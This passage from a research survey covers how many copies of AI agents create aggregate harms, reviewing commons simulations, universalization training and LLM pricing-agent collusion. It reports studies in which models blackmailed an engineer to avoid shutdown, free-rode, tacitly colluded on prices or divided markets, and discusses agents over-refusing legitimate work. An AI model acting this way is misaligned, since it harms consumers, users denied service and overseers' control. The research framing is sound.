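The number of users doesn't appear in this formula. If harms and benefits simply add up, a policy that is good for 1,000 messages is good for the average message, and vice versa. The exercise usefully corrects a model's assumptions about who might be writing, but it doesn't introduce a limit on a total.

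This changes when the harm begins only above a threshold. Großmann (2026) points out in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that public bodies rely on the effort it takes to submit a comment, application or filing, and that AI can reduce this effort enough for submissions to overwhelm them. Suppose an agency can read 5,000 comments on a proposed rule, and 20,000 people each ask a copy of a model to write one. None of the senders means any harm, and every comment is legitimate. To notice the problem, a copy would have to consider the combined effect of 20,000 comments as well as who is asking for them. Even then, it is far from clear that refusing to help people write to their government would be the better policy.

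Policy-level thinking does address a total in one case that Askell and colleagues mention, where a user splits a harmful task into innocuous-looking pieces. It can help there because a policy of answering every piece amounts to completing the task. They also warn that because Claude talks with so many people at once, nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. This effect would not be visible in any single conversation.

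The document's clearest example of an aggregate concerns illegitimate seizures of power, which have needed soldiers, officials and citizens to cooperate and which fail if enough of them refuse. AI could do these people's work instead. Askell and colleagues therefore want Claude to think of itself as one, or perhaps many, of the "many hands" that power grabs have required, and to refuse to help even if Anthropic asks.

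Many copies of a model don't provide the same protection as many officials, because the copies don't refuse independently. Suppose a coup needs 1,000 officials and fails if 200 refuse. If each official independently has a 30% chance of refusing, about 300 will refuse, and the coup is practically certain to fail. Now replace the officials with 1,000 copies of a model, and suppose there is a 30% chance that its training has made it refuse such orders. Either all the copies refuse or none do, so the coup succeeds 70% of the time. A model therefore needs to be much more reliable than a typical official to provide the same protection. But a model's policy of refusing stops the plan, which a single official's refusal may not do.

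OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, in October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company wants its models to use good judgment where their instructions run out "while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight". Newsroom America's summary, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions as part of minimising harm. An overloaded agency would be a foreseeable consequence of 20,000 comments, but not of one, so how this principle applies depends on whether "a model's actions" means those of one instance or of all of them.

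Other parts of the Spec weigh against models enforcing limits on their own initiative. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage warning that a model which privately decides "what future society should choose" undermines human agency. The model should raise overlooked consequences and leave the decision to people. Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI moved the principle on controlling side effects to a level that users can override.

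### Should agents or institutions carry the constraint?

One objection to all this reasoning is that institutions should manage totals. In *The Basic Structure as Subject* (1977), John Rawls argued more generally that many separate agreements, each of them fair, can together erode the conditions that made them fair, and that no rules individuals could follow in practice would prevent this. Institutions such as the tax system therefore have to make corrections, which leaves individuals free to deal with one another case by case.

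AI agents are in a worse position than people to judge totals. Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI but was giving a personal view, writes in *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution* (2026) that many instances of a model run only long enough to finish a subtask and don't know where it fits. A model therefore knows much less than a human employee about all the ways it is being used, and its behaviour is not necessarily the main route to safety. Askell and colleagues partly agree, saying that Anthropic can see patterns across many interactions that may not be visible in a single conversation, and that Claude need not act as the last line of defence.

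Agents also lack the authority to choose their own thresholds. Barak argues that a major reason to have rules is that people can debate them, settle on them and then all follow them, including those who disagree. The four-fifths rule is one such choice, and another society could have picked 0.7 or 0.9. An agent that adopts its own ratio replaces a public decision with its own preference.

The third worry is that agents will refuse legitimate work. Suppose 2% of requests of some kind contribute to a harmful total, and an agent correctly identifies 90% of those that contribute and 90% of those that don't. Out of 10,000 requests, it refuses 180 of the 200 that contribute and 980 of the 9,800 that don't, so about 84% of its refusals are mistakes. If all copies of a model make the same mistake, everyone who needs a service could be refused it. Askell and colleagues count such costs explicitly,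 and write that unhelpfulness is never trivially "safe".

These are strong points wherever an institution has the data. A lender that can pool its decisions should calculate its own approval ratio and adjust its agents, instead of hoping that 1,000 instances will each guess the right correction. But institutions can't act on data they don't have. Großmann describes a small hacking group that gets an AI system to explain the architecture of unfamiliar software, interpret some logs and adapt some code. Each piece of help is acceptable alone, but together they may enable an attack that the group would otherwise have abandoned. No regulator sees those conversations, and if the group spreads its questions over several companies' models, no single developer sees them all.

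Großmann argues that aligning each agent does not guarantee an aligned group. He cites an experiment by Shen and colleagues in which multi-agent organisations built from models trained to follow Claude's constitution achieved business goals better than single agents but did worse on the constitution's ethical principles. He concedes that neither this study nor the similar ones he cites shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. He also doesn't want to leave totals to institutions alone. If agents start to overwhelm a public submission system, he wants the developers and the affected institution to work on the problem together.

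Agents can contribute to this by recording what they know, without estimating any total. In the lending example, an instance could write on each file that the applicant was borderline and that it refused because of a short credit history. One such note would reveal nothing unusual, but ninety from group B would show the lender which criterion was lowering its ratio, and that reversing those refusals would not mean lending to people who were clearly bad risks. The approval counts alone wouldn't show either. The lender, which has the data and mandate that the instances lack, would then decide what to do. This fits Askell and colleagues' advice that Claude should generally prefer raising concerns, asking for clarification or declining to proceed over taking drastic action on its own.

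Reporting fails if nobody reads the notes, or if the institution that receives them is causing the harm. If an agent reports a coup to the people organising it, for example, the copies' refusal may be the only check left.

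## Experiments that make language-model agents consider everyone acting alike

Universalization doesn't require a tally or a coordinator, so researchers can test it just by adding one sentence to a prompt. The best-known test uses GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues built for *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) to see whether language-model agents can sustain a shared resource.

### Five agents and one lake

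Five agents, all copies of the same model, share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately chooses a catch, and the simulation carries out all five choices at once. The agents then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses and fishing ends. Otherwise a run lasts twelve months. Two other scenarios use the same arithmetic for sheep on a pasture and factories that pollute a river.

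The sustainable catch is the largest total catch that lets the stock return to its current level. For a stock h that grows by a factor g, it is the largest x for which g(h − x) ≥ h. The fish double (g = 2), so the sustainable catch is half the stock, or a tenth of the stock for each of the five agents. The table shows what can happen in the first month, when the lake is full.

| Catch per agent (tons) | Total catch | Left in the lake | Stock next month | Sustainable catch per agent next month |
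|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 10 |
| 12 | 60 | 40 | 80 | 8 |
| 15 | 75 | 25 | 50 | 5 |
| 20 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If only one agent takes 12 tons and the others take 10 each, the stock returns to 96 tons. That agent gains 2 tons, and everyone's sustainable share falls by just 0.4 tons.

Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each scenario, with instructions that avoided encouraging either greed or cooperation.

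| Model | Runs that lasted twelve months | Average months survived |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 of 15 | 9.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7 of 15 | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6 of 15 | 6.6 |
| Qwen-110B | 3 of 15 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4 | 1 of 15 | 3.9 |
| Eight others, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B | 0 of 15 | 1.0 to 1.8 |

Developers have long since replaced these models, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but the experiments around them remain more useful. When Piatti and colleagues stopped the four best models' agents from talking, overuse rose by 22%. They also added a newcomer, told to care only about its own profit, to groups of four GPT-4o agents that had had three months to settle on a norm. The share of runs that lasted the full year fell from 53% to 33%, though in some runs the others persuaded the newcomer to catch less.

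### A sentence that contains the answer

To test universalization, Piatti and colleagues added a statement to each agent's memory that the stock would shrink next month if everyone took more than a certain amount, which the simulation filled in. (The published formula gives the group's total, 50 tons for a full lake, but the statement only makes sense with each agent's share, 10 tons.) Excluding cases that already had perfect survival, groups lasted four months longer on average. Each agent's total catch rose by 29 tons, out of a possible 120.

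Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishery experiment and added newer models. They ran each setup only three times for the comparison.

| Model | Months survived without the sentence | Months survived with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 | 12 | 12 |
| GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 | 1 | 12 |
| Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B | 2 | 12 |
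| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 7.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 6.7 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B | 1 | 1 |

The paper's prose credits the smaller Qwen model with the larger gain, but its tables show the opposite.

Without the sentence, five GPT-4o-mini agents emptied the lake in the first month, catching 20 tons each before they could talk. They each caught the maximum of 120 tons over the year when the sentence was included. The two Llama 2 models overfished immediately with or without it, so a model also has to be capable enough to use the hint.

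GPT-4o gave the most revealing result. It survived all twelve months with and without the sentence, but adding the sentence raised its catch from 71 tons per agent to 116. A warning about overfishing gives a cautious agent no reason to fish more, but knowing exactly where the limit is does. Much of the effect credited to "universalization" therefore probably came from the number in the sentence. A cleaner test would ask agents what happens if everyone does the same without telling them the answer.

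So the experiment shows that agents can use a known limit. Piatti and colleagues used written problems to study whether agents can also work out the limit themselves. Models that were better at calculating the sustainable catch also survived longer in the simulation. But when models had to choose a catch without group discussion, none picked a sustainable amount more than 30% of the time. And GovSim's limit is easy to find, since the agents know the stock, the growth rate and the number of users. An instance that handles one loan application has no comparable information about the approval ratio.

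Arithmetic wasn't the only obstacle, though. Curvo and colleagues kept the mathematics of the fishery but changed the story to a shared house where agents have to take out the trash. In this version, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 2 13B lasted all twelve months without a hint. The agents also discussed taking turns, which they never did when fishing. A model that manages a total in one setting may fail in another that differs only in its story.

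In mixed groups, survival depended on how many agents used each model. Groups of four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent survived the year in all three runs. Groups of three DeepSeek-V3 agents and two GPT-4o-mini agents survived in only one run of three. With two DeepSeek-V3 agents and three GPT-4o-mini agents, the lake collapsed in the first month every time. The GPT-4o-mini agents did cut back once the others had explained the problem, but by then the first harvest had often done too much damage.

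### Agents that learn the limit for themselves

A learning algorithm can find a sustainable policy that nobody has told it. Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari (2026), in *Kant-Q*, built universalization into Q-learning. Their agents are simple learners with a table of values, not language models. Each one estimates only what it would earn if everyone took the same action:

1. The agent usually picks the action with the best estimate, and sometimes a random one.
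2. It observes its own reward and a single bit that indicates whether all the agents acted alike.
3. If they did, it updates its estimate for that action. If they didn't, it learns nothing from the round.

Ordinary Q-learners have trouble in groups because the other agents keep changing their behaviour. This method avoids that problem because every update comes from a round in which all the agents did the same thing. Bharadwaj and colleagues prove that all the agents' Q-tables converge to the same values, and that these values identify the best policy for everyone to share. In the GovSim fishery, with up to 200 agents, the method sustained the fish stock with equal catches, while the algorithms they compared it with did worse.

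Matching rounds can be very rare. If five agents choose at random among eleven possible catches, they all match about once in 14,641 rounds. Bharadwaj and colleagues solve this by giving the agents shared random numbers for their experiments, so that they all try the same thing. The shared numbers and the one-bit signal that reports a match both require some coordination, and the method remains vulnerable to an agent that defects.

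Acting alike also fails when a task needs agents to do different things. In *Theory of Scene* (2026), Yuan, Fang and colleagues had two copies of a model collect balls from a table, where a ball counted only if exactly one copy chose it. With no randomness in their output, the copies chose the same ball, collided, corrected themselves in the same way and collided again. They never finished, even when the prompts named one Leader and the other Follower.

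Yuan and colleagues' remedy is a prompt that has each agent first decide whether the team should converge on one target or divide the targets up, and then take the part that matches its own label. In GovSim, agents given this prompt achieved a total gain of 400, compared with 207 for agents that tried to predict one another. The agents universalize a rule for dividing the work, much like a rule that uses serial numbers to let exactly 100 of 1,000 copies act.

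### Reasoning models that free-ride

Better reasoning can make agents cooperate less. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a public-goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, an agent receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common pool, which the game multiplies by 1.6 and divides equally. If all seven share one pool, a token returns only about 0.23 tokens to the agent that contributed it, so a selfish agent gives nothing. But if everyone contributes a token, everyone gets 1.6 back. Agents can also join a group whose members can pay to reward or punish one another.

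Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues counted an agent as free-riding when it contributed five tokens or fewer. OpenAI's o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, free-rode 69% of the time, and o1-preview did so 51% of the time. Four models without that training, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, never did. One o1-mini agent wrote that, with no mechanism to enforce cooperation, contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. That was correct for one agent, but with seven copies reasoning the same way, o1-mini earned about 40 tokens a round, compared with 48 for GPT-4o.

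The pattern has exceptions. OpenAI's o3-mini free-rode 7% of the time at its low reasoning setting, never at medium and 30% at high, though the high setting and o1-preview each had only one run. The prompts also didn't give the agents a goal, so the experiment measures what goal the models assumed. All of the models date from early 2025 or before. *Draining the Energy Commons*, a 2026 paper on shared energy use, cites later work in which capable models failed to cooperate even when coordination required no sacrifice.

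### Agents that write their own limits

Agents that don't restrain themselves voluntarily may still agree to rules that bind them all. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let five agents in a GovSim fishery write laws as short Python programs. Software tests each proposal on a copy of the game, the agents vote, and a law that wins a majority applies in every later round. Each agent needs seven units of fish a month or it eventually starves. Rehm used eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, with five runs each.

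When the lake could feed everyone, groups with laws avoided starvation in 30 of 40 runs, compared with 21 of 40 for groups without laws. The difference is significant by itself (p = 0.035) but not after correcting for Rehm's six comparisons (p = 0.21). Caps on catches were the most common type of proposal across all conditions, and about a third of them passed.

In the harshest version, the sustainable catch shrinks to 28 units a month, which feeds four agents but not five. Laws then made almost no difference. One run in 40 avoided starvation with laws, and none did without them. The agents often proposed expelling someone but rarely voted for it. Across the main experiments, only 1.6% of expulsion laws passed when the preview named the agent to be expelled.

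Rehm then reran the vote on a single law with small changes. The law won 8% of votes when the preview named who would be expelled and 55% when the expulsion would happen in some later round. The agents' willingness to meet the limit depended heavily on how the ballot presented the expulsion.

Extended reasoning raised the number of runs that survived without starvation from one to 11 of 40, always by reducing the group's membership. Starting with savings helped equally often and nearly always kept all five agents in the group. Reasoning doesn't make agents more selfish in every setting, but success that depends on shrinking the group is uncomfortable. A cap on the total doesn't determine who should bear the burden, and the rule "everyone does the same" doesn't settle this when an equal share is too small to live on.

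### Training a preference for universalizing

Training might make a model consider everyone acting alike out of habit, without a prompt raising the question every time. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, training the finished model further on new examples. They trained one version to be self-interested and another to universalize. Each learned from only 400 examples, all prisoner's dilemmas in which one player moves first and the other sees that move before replying. The examples included the calculation as well as the answer.

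The universalizing version gives equal weight to what a strategy earns against the expected opponent and what it would earn if the opponent used the same strategy. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 65 and mutual defection gives each 25, while a lone defector gets 90 and a lone cooperator gets 10. The expected opponent cooperates as often as people did in an earlier experiment, which was 33% of the time when moving first, 28% in reply to cooperation and 11% in reply to defection. Each player is equally likely to move first.

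| Strategy | Payoff against the expected opponent | Payoff against a copy of itself | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 39.3 | 25 | 32.2 |
| Cooperate first, and reply in kind | 31.8 | 65 | 48.4 |

The self-interested version should therefore defect, and the universalizing one should cooperate. In tests on six sets of payoffs, when the other player cooperated, the original GPT-4o also cooperated 98% of the time, whatever the payoffs. The self-interested version never cooperated in response, and the universalizing version did so 89% of the time.

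Its exceptions made sense because they came when mutual cooperation paid only 45, whereas each player would average 50 over both roles if everyone exploited the first mover. Simply describing the preference in the prompt didn't produce this sensitivity to payoffs. The training was still imperfect, since the self-interested version always cooperated when it moved first, even though its stated beliefs made that a losing choice.

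Lu and colleagues also tested the models on problems unlike the training examples. They asked each model how willing it would be to buy a self-driving car that sacrifices its passengers to save more pedestrians. The self-interested version rated its willingness at 88 out of 100 with a coworker on board, but only 20 with a family member. The universalizing version stayed at 66 or 67. But the original GPT-4o was nearly as steady, at 71 and 66, so this is weak evidence that the training taught impartiality.

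The pricing test is more directly relevant to aggregate constraints. Two copies of a model each set a price for 300 rounds in a simulated market where the competitive price is 1.47 and a monopolist would charge 1.93. The table gives average prices over the last 20 rounds of three runs.

| Agents | Prompt that stresses long-run profit | Prompt that mentions undercutting rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | 1.84 | 1.53 |
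| Self-interested | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| Universalizing | 1.64 | 1.44 |

The universalizing agents charged the least under both prompts, and slightly less than the competitive price under the second. Lu and colleagues consider this consistent with a preference for outcomes that everyone could adopt.

The trained preference predicts the opposite. A seller that asks "what if we both charged this?" and counts only its own profit will find the monopoly price best. If two such sellers gave that question half the weight in their decisions, they would settle at about 1.71 in a single round under the paper's demand formula, well above the competitive price. Universalizing among sellers would therefore hurt customers by raising prices, as collusion does.

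The low prices must therefore come from something else. The model may have learned a vaguer lesson about behaving morally that takes buyers into account, or it may have become less responsive to profit. Three runs are too few to tell which. Either way, a developer who trains agents to universalize has to specify who "everyone" is, because two sellers who consider only each other can satisfy the test at their customers' expense.

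### Whether trained principles carry over

Anthropic has studied more systematically how far training on one kind of situation affects behaviour in another. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas in which it could pursue its goal through wrongdoing, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The model did wrong in 22% of cases on average. They then trained copies of it on different material.

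| Additional training | Rate of wrongdoing |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also explains its ethical reasons | About 3% |
| The same, with nearly three times as much text | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | About 1% or lower |

The advice in the last row worked with 28 times less text than the training in the row above, even though the model never faced a dilemma of its own in those conversations. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader audit, whereas training on dilemmas like those in the test mostly improved the test score. The quality of the reasons mattered a lot. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped having Claude rewrite the advice to fit its constitution, the rate of wrongdoing was 19%.

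In other experiments, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though few of them resembled the test. Such gains persisted through later reinforcement learning.

Anthropic's researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like the test. Its blackmail rate was near zero, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues warn that a score of zero on their dilemmas doesn't rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere, and say it is unclear whether their methods will keep working as models become more capable.

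Aggregate constraints are a harder case than blackmail because a single transcript is enough to recognise blackmail as wrong, but not a catch of 12 tons. The results still suggest a way to train for them. A developer could have a model advise a fishery manager, a lender and a licensing office on the combined effects of many small decisions, and explain its reasons each time. The developer could then test the model on a task with a different kind of total, such as booking scarce appointments, using a prompt that mentions neither the limit nor the other copies.

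## Pricing agents in experiments and in real markets

Researchers know more about how pricing agents push a market's prices too high than about how to train them not to. Since 2020, researchers have run many versions of one experiment and tested a few remedies in it.

### The standard experiment

Two firms each sell one product and set their prices at the same moment, round after round. Each unit costs 1 to make. Customers follow a logit rule, under which a product's share of customers falls smoothly as its price rises. Firm 1's share is

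e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1),

where p₁ and p₂ are the prices and the final 1 stands for people who buy nothing. The competitive price is about 1.47. If both firms charge it, neither can raise its profit in that round by changing its own price. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.92. The table shows profits per round with 100 potential customers.

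| Firm 1's price | Firm 2's price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| 1.92 | 1.92 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| 1.66 | 1.92 | 41.2 | 20.0 |

A firm that undercuts a rival charging 1.92 gains about 7.5 in the first round. If the rival then charges the competitive price forever, the firm earns about 11.4 less in every later round than if it had kept its price. A firm that values the next round at more than about 39% of the current one therefore does better by not undercutting. High prices can last this way without any agreement, which economists call tacit collusion.

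The collusion index measures how far a market has moved towards monopoly:

(average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

The measure is 0 at the competitive profit and 1 at the monopoly profit, so an average profit of 28 gives about 0.5. Some researchers use prices in the formula instead of profits. The two versions can disagree because raising the price above the monopoly level drives away enough customers to lower profit, even though those who still buy pay more.

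In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues tested Q-learning agents in this market. The agents learned to keep prices well above 1.47 and to respond to a price cut by lowering their own prices for several rounds. But they learned very slowly, and competitors could easily exploit them. Other simple learning algorithms often compete. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues paired seven standard algorithms in a harsher market, where the cheapest seller gets every customer. After ten million rounds, prices in 25 of the 28 pairings were near the competitive level.

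### High prices without an instruction to collude

Language models don't need that training period. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave each firm an agent based on GPT-4. In every round, the agent received both firms' prices and its own sales and profits from up to 100 past rounds, along with notes it had written to itself. Its prompt didn't give the demand formula or mention that its rival was a program, and the agents could not communicate.

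The prompt made long-run profit the top priority and did not mention collusion. One version added that the agent should not "take actions which undermine profitability", and a second added that pricing below a competitor usually increases sales. Fish and colleagues ran each version 21 times for 300 rounds and averaged the last 50 rounds.

Both versions of the prompt led to prices above the competitive level. The version that mentioned undercutting produced an average price of 1.69 and a collusion index of about 0.55. The other version produced much higher prices, in some runs above the monopoly level, and profits close to a monopolist's. The reminder about undercutting gave agents no new information, since agents without it also knew, when asked, that lower prices sell more.

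The result held under random changes in demand and differences in product quality. The average price stayed at 1.69 even when the agents were told to prefer earlier profits to later ones, which should have made them less willing to forgo a quick gain. The prompt's wording also affected bidding in auctions. When two agents bid repeatedly for an item, each made an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value if told that lower bids mean lower payments, but only 0.6% if told that higher bids win more often.

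In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the pricing experiment with GPT-5.2, using the prompt that had led to higher prices. The average price was 1.79 and the average profit 27.2, for a collusion index of 0.43. Two sellers that both charged 1.79 throughout would have had an index of 0.89, so prices must have varied a lot between runs or between sellers. A merchant can't rule out collusion by asking the model, because ChatGPT answered no when Fish and colleagues asked whether it would lead a merchant to collude.

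### A warning, a charge and a new competitor

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, tried three remedies on agents based on DeepSeek-V3.1, a model from 2025:

- The warning told agents that an antitrust regulator was monitoring the market and that sustained high prices might bring penalties.
- Expected damages reduced the profit that each agent saw whenever it overcharged. Nobody told the agents about this charge.
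- The added competitor was a simple program that picked a random price close to 1.47 in every round.

The table gives average prices over the last 50 rounds of seven runs, with the collusion index in brackets. This index uses prices.

| Remedy | Prompt that stresses profitability | Prompt that mentions undercutting | Competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 (0.57) | 1.40 (−0.17) | 1.47 |
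| Warning | 1.58 (0.24) | 1.45 (−0.04) | 1.47 |
| Expected damages | 1.51 (0.08) | 1.43 (−0.09) | 1.47 |
| Added competitor | 1.33 (−0.37) | 1.29 (−0.57) | 1.39 |

Under the first prompt, all seven runs without a remedy ended above the competitive price. Six runs ended above it with the warning, three with expected damages, and none with the added competitor.

Each seller is charged damages equal to the probability of detection multiplied by its accumulated overcharges. The probability starts at 2% and rises when average prices over the last 25 rounds have been well above the competitive level, or when prices have just gone up. Each round, 10% of the old total is removed and 15% of the new overcharge is added. Two sellers that settle at the monopoly price face a detection probability of 66% and a charge of 16.3 each. Each keeps 17.4, less than the 22.3 it would earn by competing.

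This is much like a shadow price, because it makes each seller's score depend on its own contribution to a market-wide overcharge. But Garra chose the schedule by hand instead of adjusting it until prices met a limit, and the schedule leaves some collusion profitable. Two sellers that both set a price of 1.65 keep 26.9 each after the charge, yet the agents stopped at 1.51. Incentives at the final prices can't fully explain that. The extra charge when prices rise may have discouraged the agents from going higher.

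Adding a competitor lowered the competitive price from 1.47 to 1.39, which accounts for about 0.08 of the 0.41 fall under the first prompt. Regulators also can't add a competitor as easily as an experimenter can.

These results tentatively suggest that changing an agent's incentives works better than instructing it. Garra used one model, now more than a year old, and seven runs per condition. The significance tests compare the two prompts under each remedy, so they don't establish that damages worked better than the warning.

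Another instruction lowered prices far too much. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) told agents based on GPT-5-mini to avoid collusion, without explaining how. The average price fell from 2.31 to 1.04, barely above cost. At that price, each seller earns about a tenth of the competitive profit, so few companies would keep the instruction voluntarily.

The effect of an instruction depends heavily on its wording and on the model, and a company can't know that effect without testing the instruction. A charge can shrink as prices approach the target, which makes overshooting less likely, but whoever sets the charge needs a good estimate of the competitive price.

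### Agents that divide a market

Sellers can also avoid competition by dividing the market between them. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) tested this with two firms that could each make two products. The firms chose how much of each to make, and each product's price was 100 minus half its total quantity. In the main setting, each firm could make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50, and the cheaper product was different for each firm.

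The table compares competition with complete division, where each firm makes only its cheaper product. Concentration is again the sum of squared market shares, but with shares expressed as fractions, so an equal split gives 0.5 and a monopoly gives 1. Consumer surplus is what the product is worth to buyers minus what they pay.

| For each product | Competition | Complete division |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the cheaper producer | 46.7 | 60 |
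| Output of the other firm | 26.7 | 0 |
| Price | 63.3 | 70 |
| Concentration | 0.54 | 1 |
| Consumer surplus, relative to competition | 1 | 0.67 |

In an experiment by Lin and colleagues, dividing the market raises each firm's total profit from 1,444 to 1,800 a round. In a representative 50-round run with GPT-4.1, the agents divided the market completely, although they could not communicate and were not told to cooperate. Consumer surplus fell to 0.73 of its competitive level. Many of the six models tested divided the markets, but only a few also held back enough output to hurt buyers.

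High concentration alone doesn't prove collusion, because some specialization is efficient when firms have different costs. Stronger evidence comes from a run with costs of 49 and 50. Competing agents would have split sales of each product almost equally, but these agents still divided the market.

Once an agent had left a market, it never went back, even though making 20 units of the abandoned product would have earned it an extra 200 in that round. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents foresaw retaliation, but agents that had merely stopped experimenting would have behaved the same way.

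Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, used this market to test published rules with enforcement. Their system works as follows:

1. A public file lists each status a firm can have (active, warned, fined or suspended), what moves a firm between them, and how it can return to good standing.
2. After every round, a monitoring program looks for signs of market division in the quantities, prices and market shares.
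3. A second program applies only the penalties that the file allows, and records each one in a log that nobody can edit.
4. Each firm's agent receives a notice of its status and of the penalties it risks.

The penalties deter a firm that cares only about profit if the chance of a penalty times its cost is at least the gain from collusion. In the example above, division earns each firm an extra 356 a round. If the chance of a penalty is one in four, the penalty has to cost at least 1,422.

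Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran each regime 90 times, pairing three models with themselves and with each other. They graded collusion from 0 to 4 by how much more concentrated and specialized production was than under competition. Enforcement lowered the average grade from 3.1 to 1.8 and the share of runs with the worst grade from 50% to 5.6%. Banning collusion in the prompt without enforcement did not reliably reduce it.

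This supports Garra's finding with three other models and many more runs. But the grades measure the same kind of pattern that the monitor penalizes, so agents could improve their grades without lowering prices much. The notices also reminded agents of the rules in every round, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the reminders from that of the penalties.

### Markets with different agents

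Competing companies rarely run identical agents. Keppo and colleagues varied one feature at a time. They used a small open model derived from DeepSeek-R1 and ran each condition ten times.

| Sellers | Average price | Excess over 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents that pursue long-run profit | 1.80 | 22% |
| One of them replaced by an agent that wants profit only now | 1.62 | 10% |
| One of them unable to see its rival's past prices | 1.58 | 7% |
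| One of them replaced by a Q-learning agent that keeps learning | 1.58 | 8% |
| One of them replaced by a smaller version of the model | 1.78 | 21% |

The third row has a simple theoretical explanation. If a firm's price cuts always bring retaliation, the firm has to value the next round at least 39% as much as the current one to keep its price high. If its rival notices only one cut in ten, that minimum rises to 87% under Keppo and colleagues' formula.

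They also report that additional sellers break up collusion, with prices 36% too high for three sellers, 11% for four and 3% for five. These percentages are too low because they compare every market with the competitive price for two sellers, and the competitive price falls as sellers join. The demand formula gives the correct competitive price for each number of sellers.

| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price for that number | Excess |
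|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 15% |

Three sellers charged exactly the monopoly price. When there were five sellers, they never settled on a common price, but even the lowest price was too high. Adding sellers beyond three weakens collusion, but less than a reader would infer from the published percentages.

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) used the cheapest models from four companies as the sellers in a four-seller market, with their reasoning turned off or reduced. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. Lee ran each combination 20 times, for 200 rounds each time.

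| Sellers | Collusion index (profits) | Average price | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Gemini and two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| One of each, including GPT | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |

The GPT market had the lowest index and the highest price. Prices there drifted so far above the monopoly price that sellers lost many customers. An auditor who looked only at profits could mistake this for fierce competition.

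Mixing models didn't reliably reduce collusion. The average index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The market with one of each model looked more competitive, but this result isn't significant after correcting for the seven mixtures tested. Which models took part mattered more. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and tended to settle at high prices, and adding it to Claude or DeepSeek made collusion worse.

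Gemini gained little from this, because its Claude and DeepSeek rivals priced a few cents below it and won more customers. A regulator that used profits to identify the seller responsible would therefore pick the wrong one.

Prices also depend on how a company connects a model to its data. In Bichler and colleagues' harsher market, agents that set a price every round after reading both sellers' past prices kept prices high. Agents that saw summaries of their own profits, and periodically chose the probability of charging each price, moved towards the competitive level when they faced each other. Bichler and colleagues conclude that auditors have to examine more than the prompt and the model.

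### Petrol stations and rents

The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stephanie Assad and colleagues reported in 2024 that margins rose in places with two rival stations when both adopted the software, but not when only one did. Stations without a nearby rival saw no increase, which suggests that the software affected competition and did not just predict demand better.

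No public record showed which stations had adopted the software, so Assad and colleagues inferred it from sudden changes in how stations set prices. To account for the possibility that stations adopted it because their margins were about to change, they used adoption across each station's brand, which depends less on local conditions. Their conclusion relies on both steps being sound.

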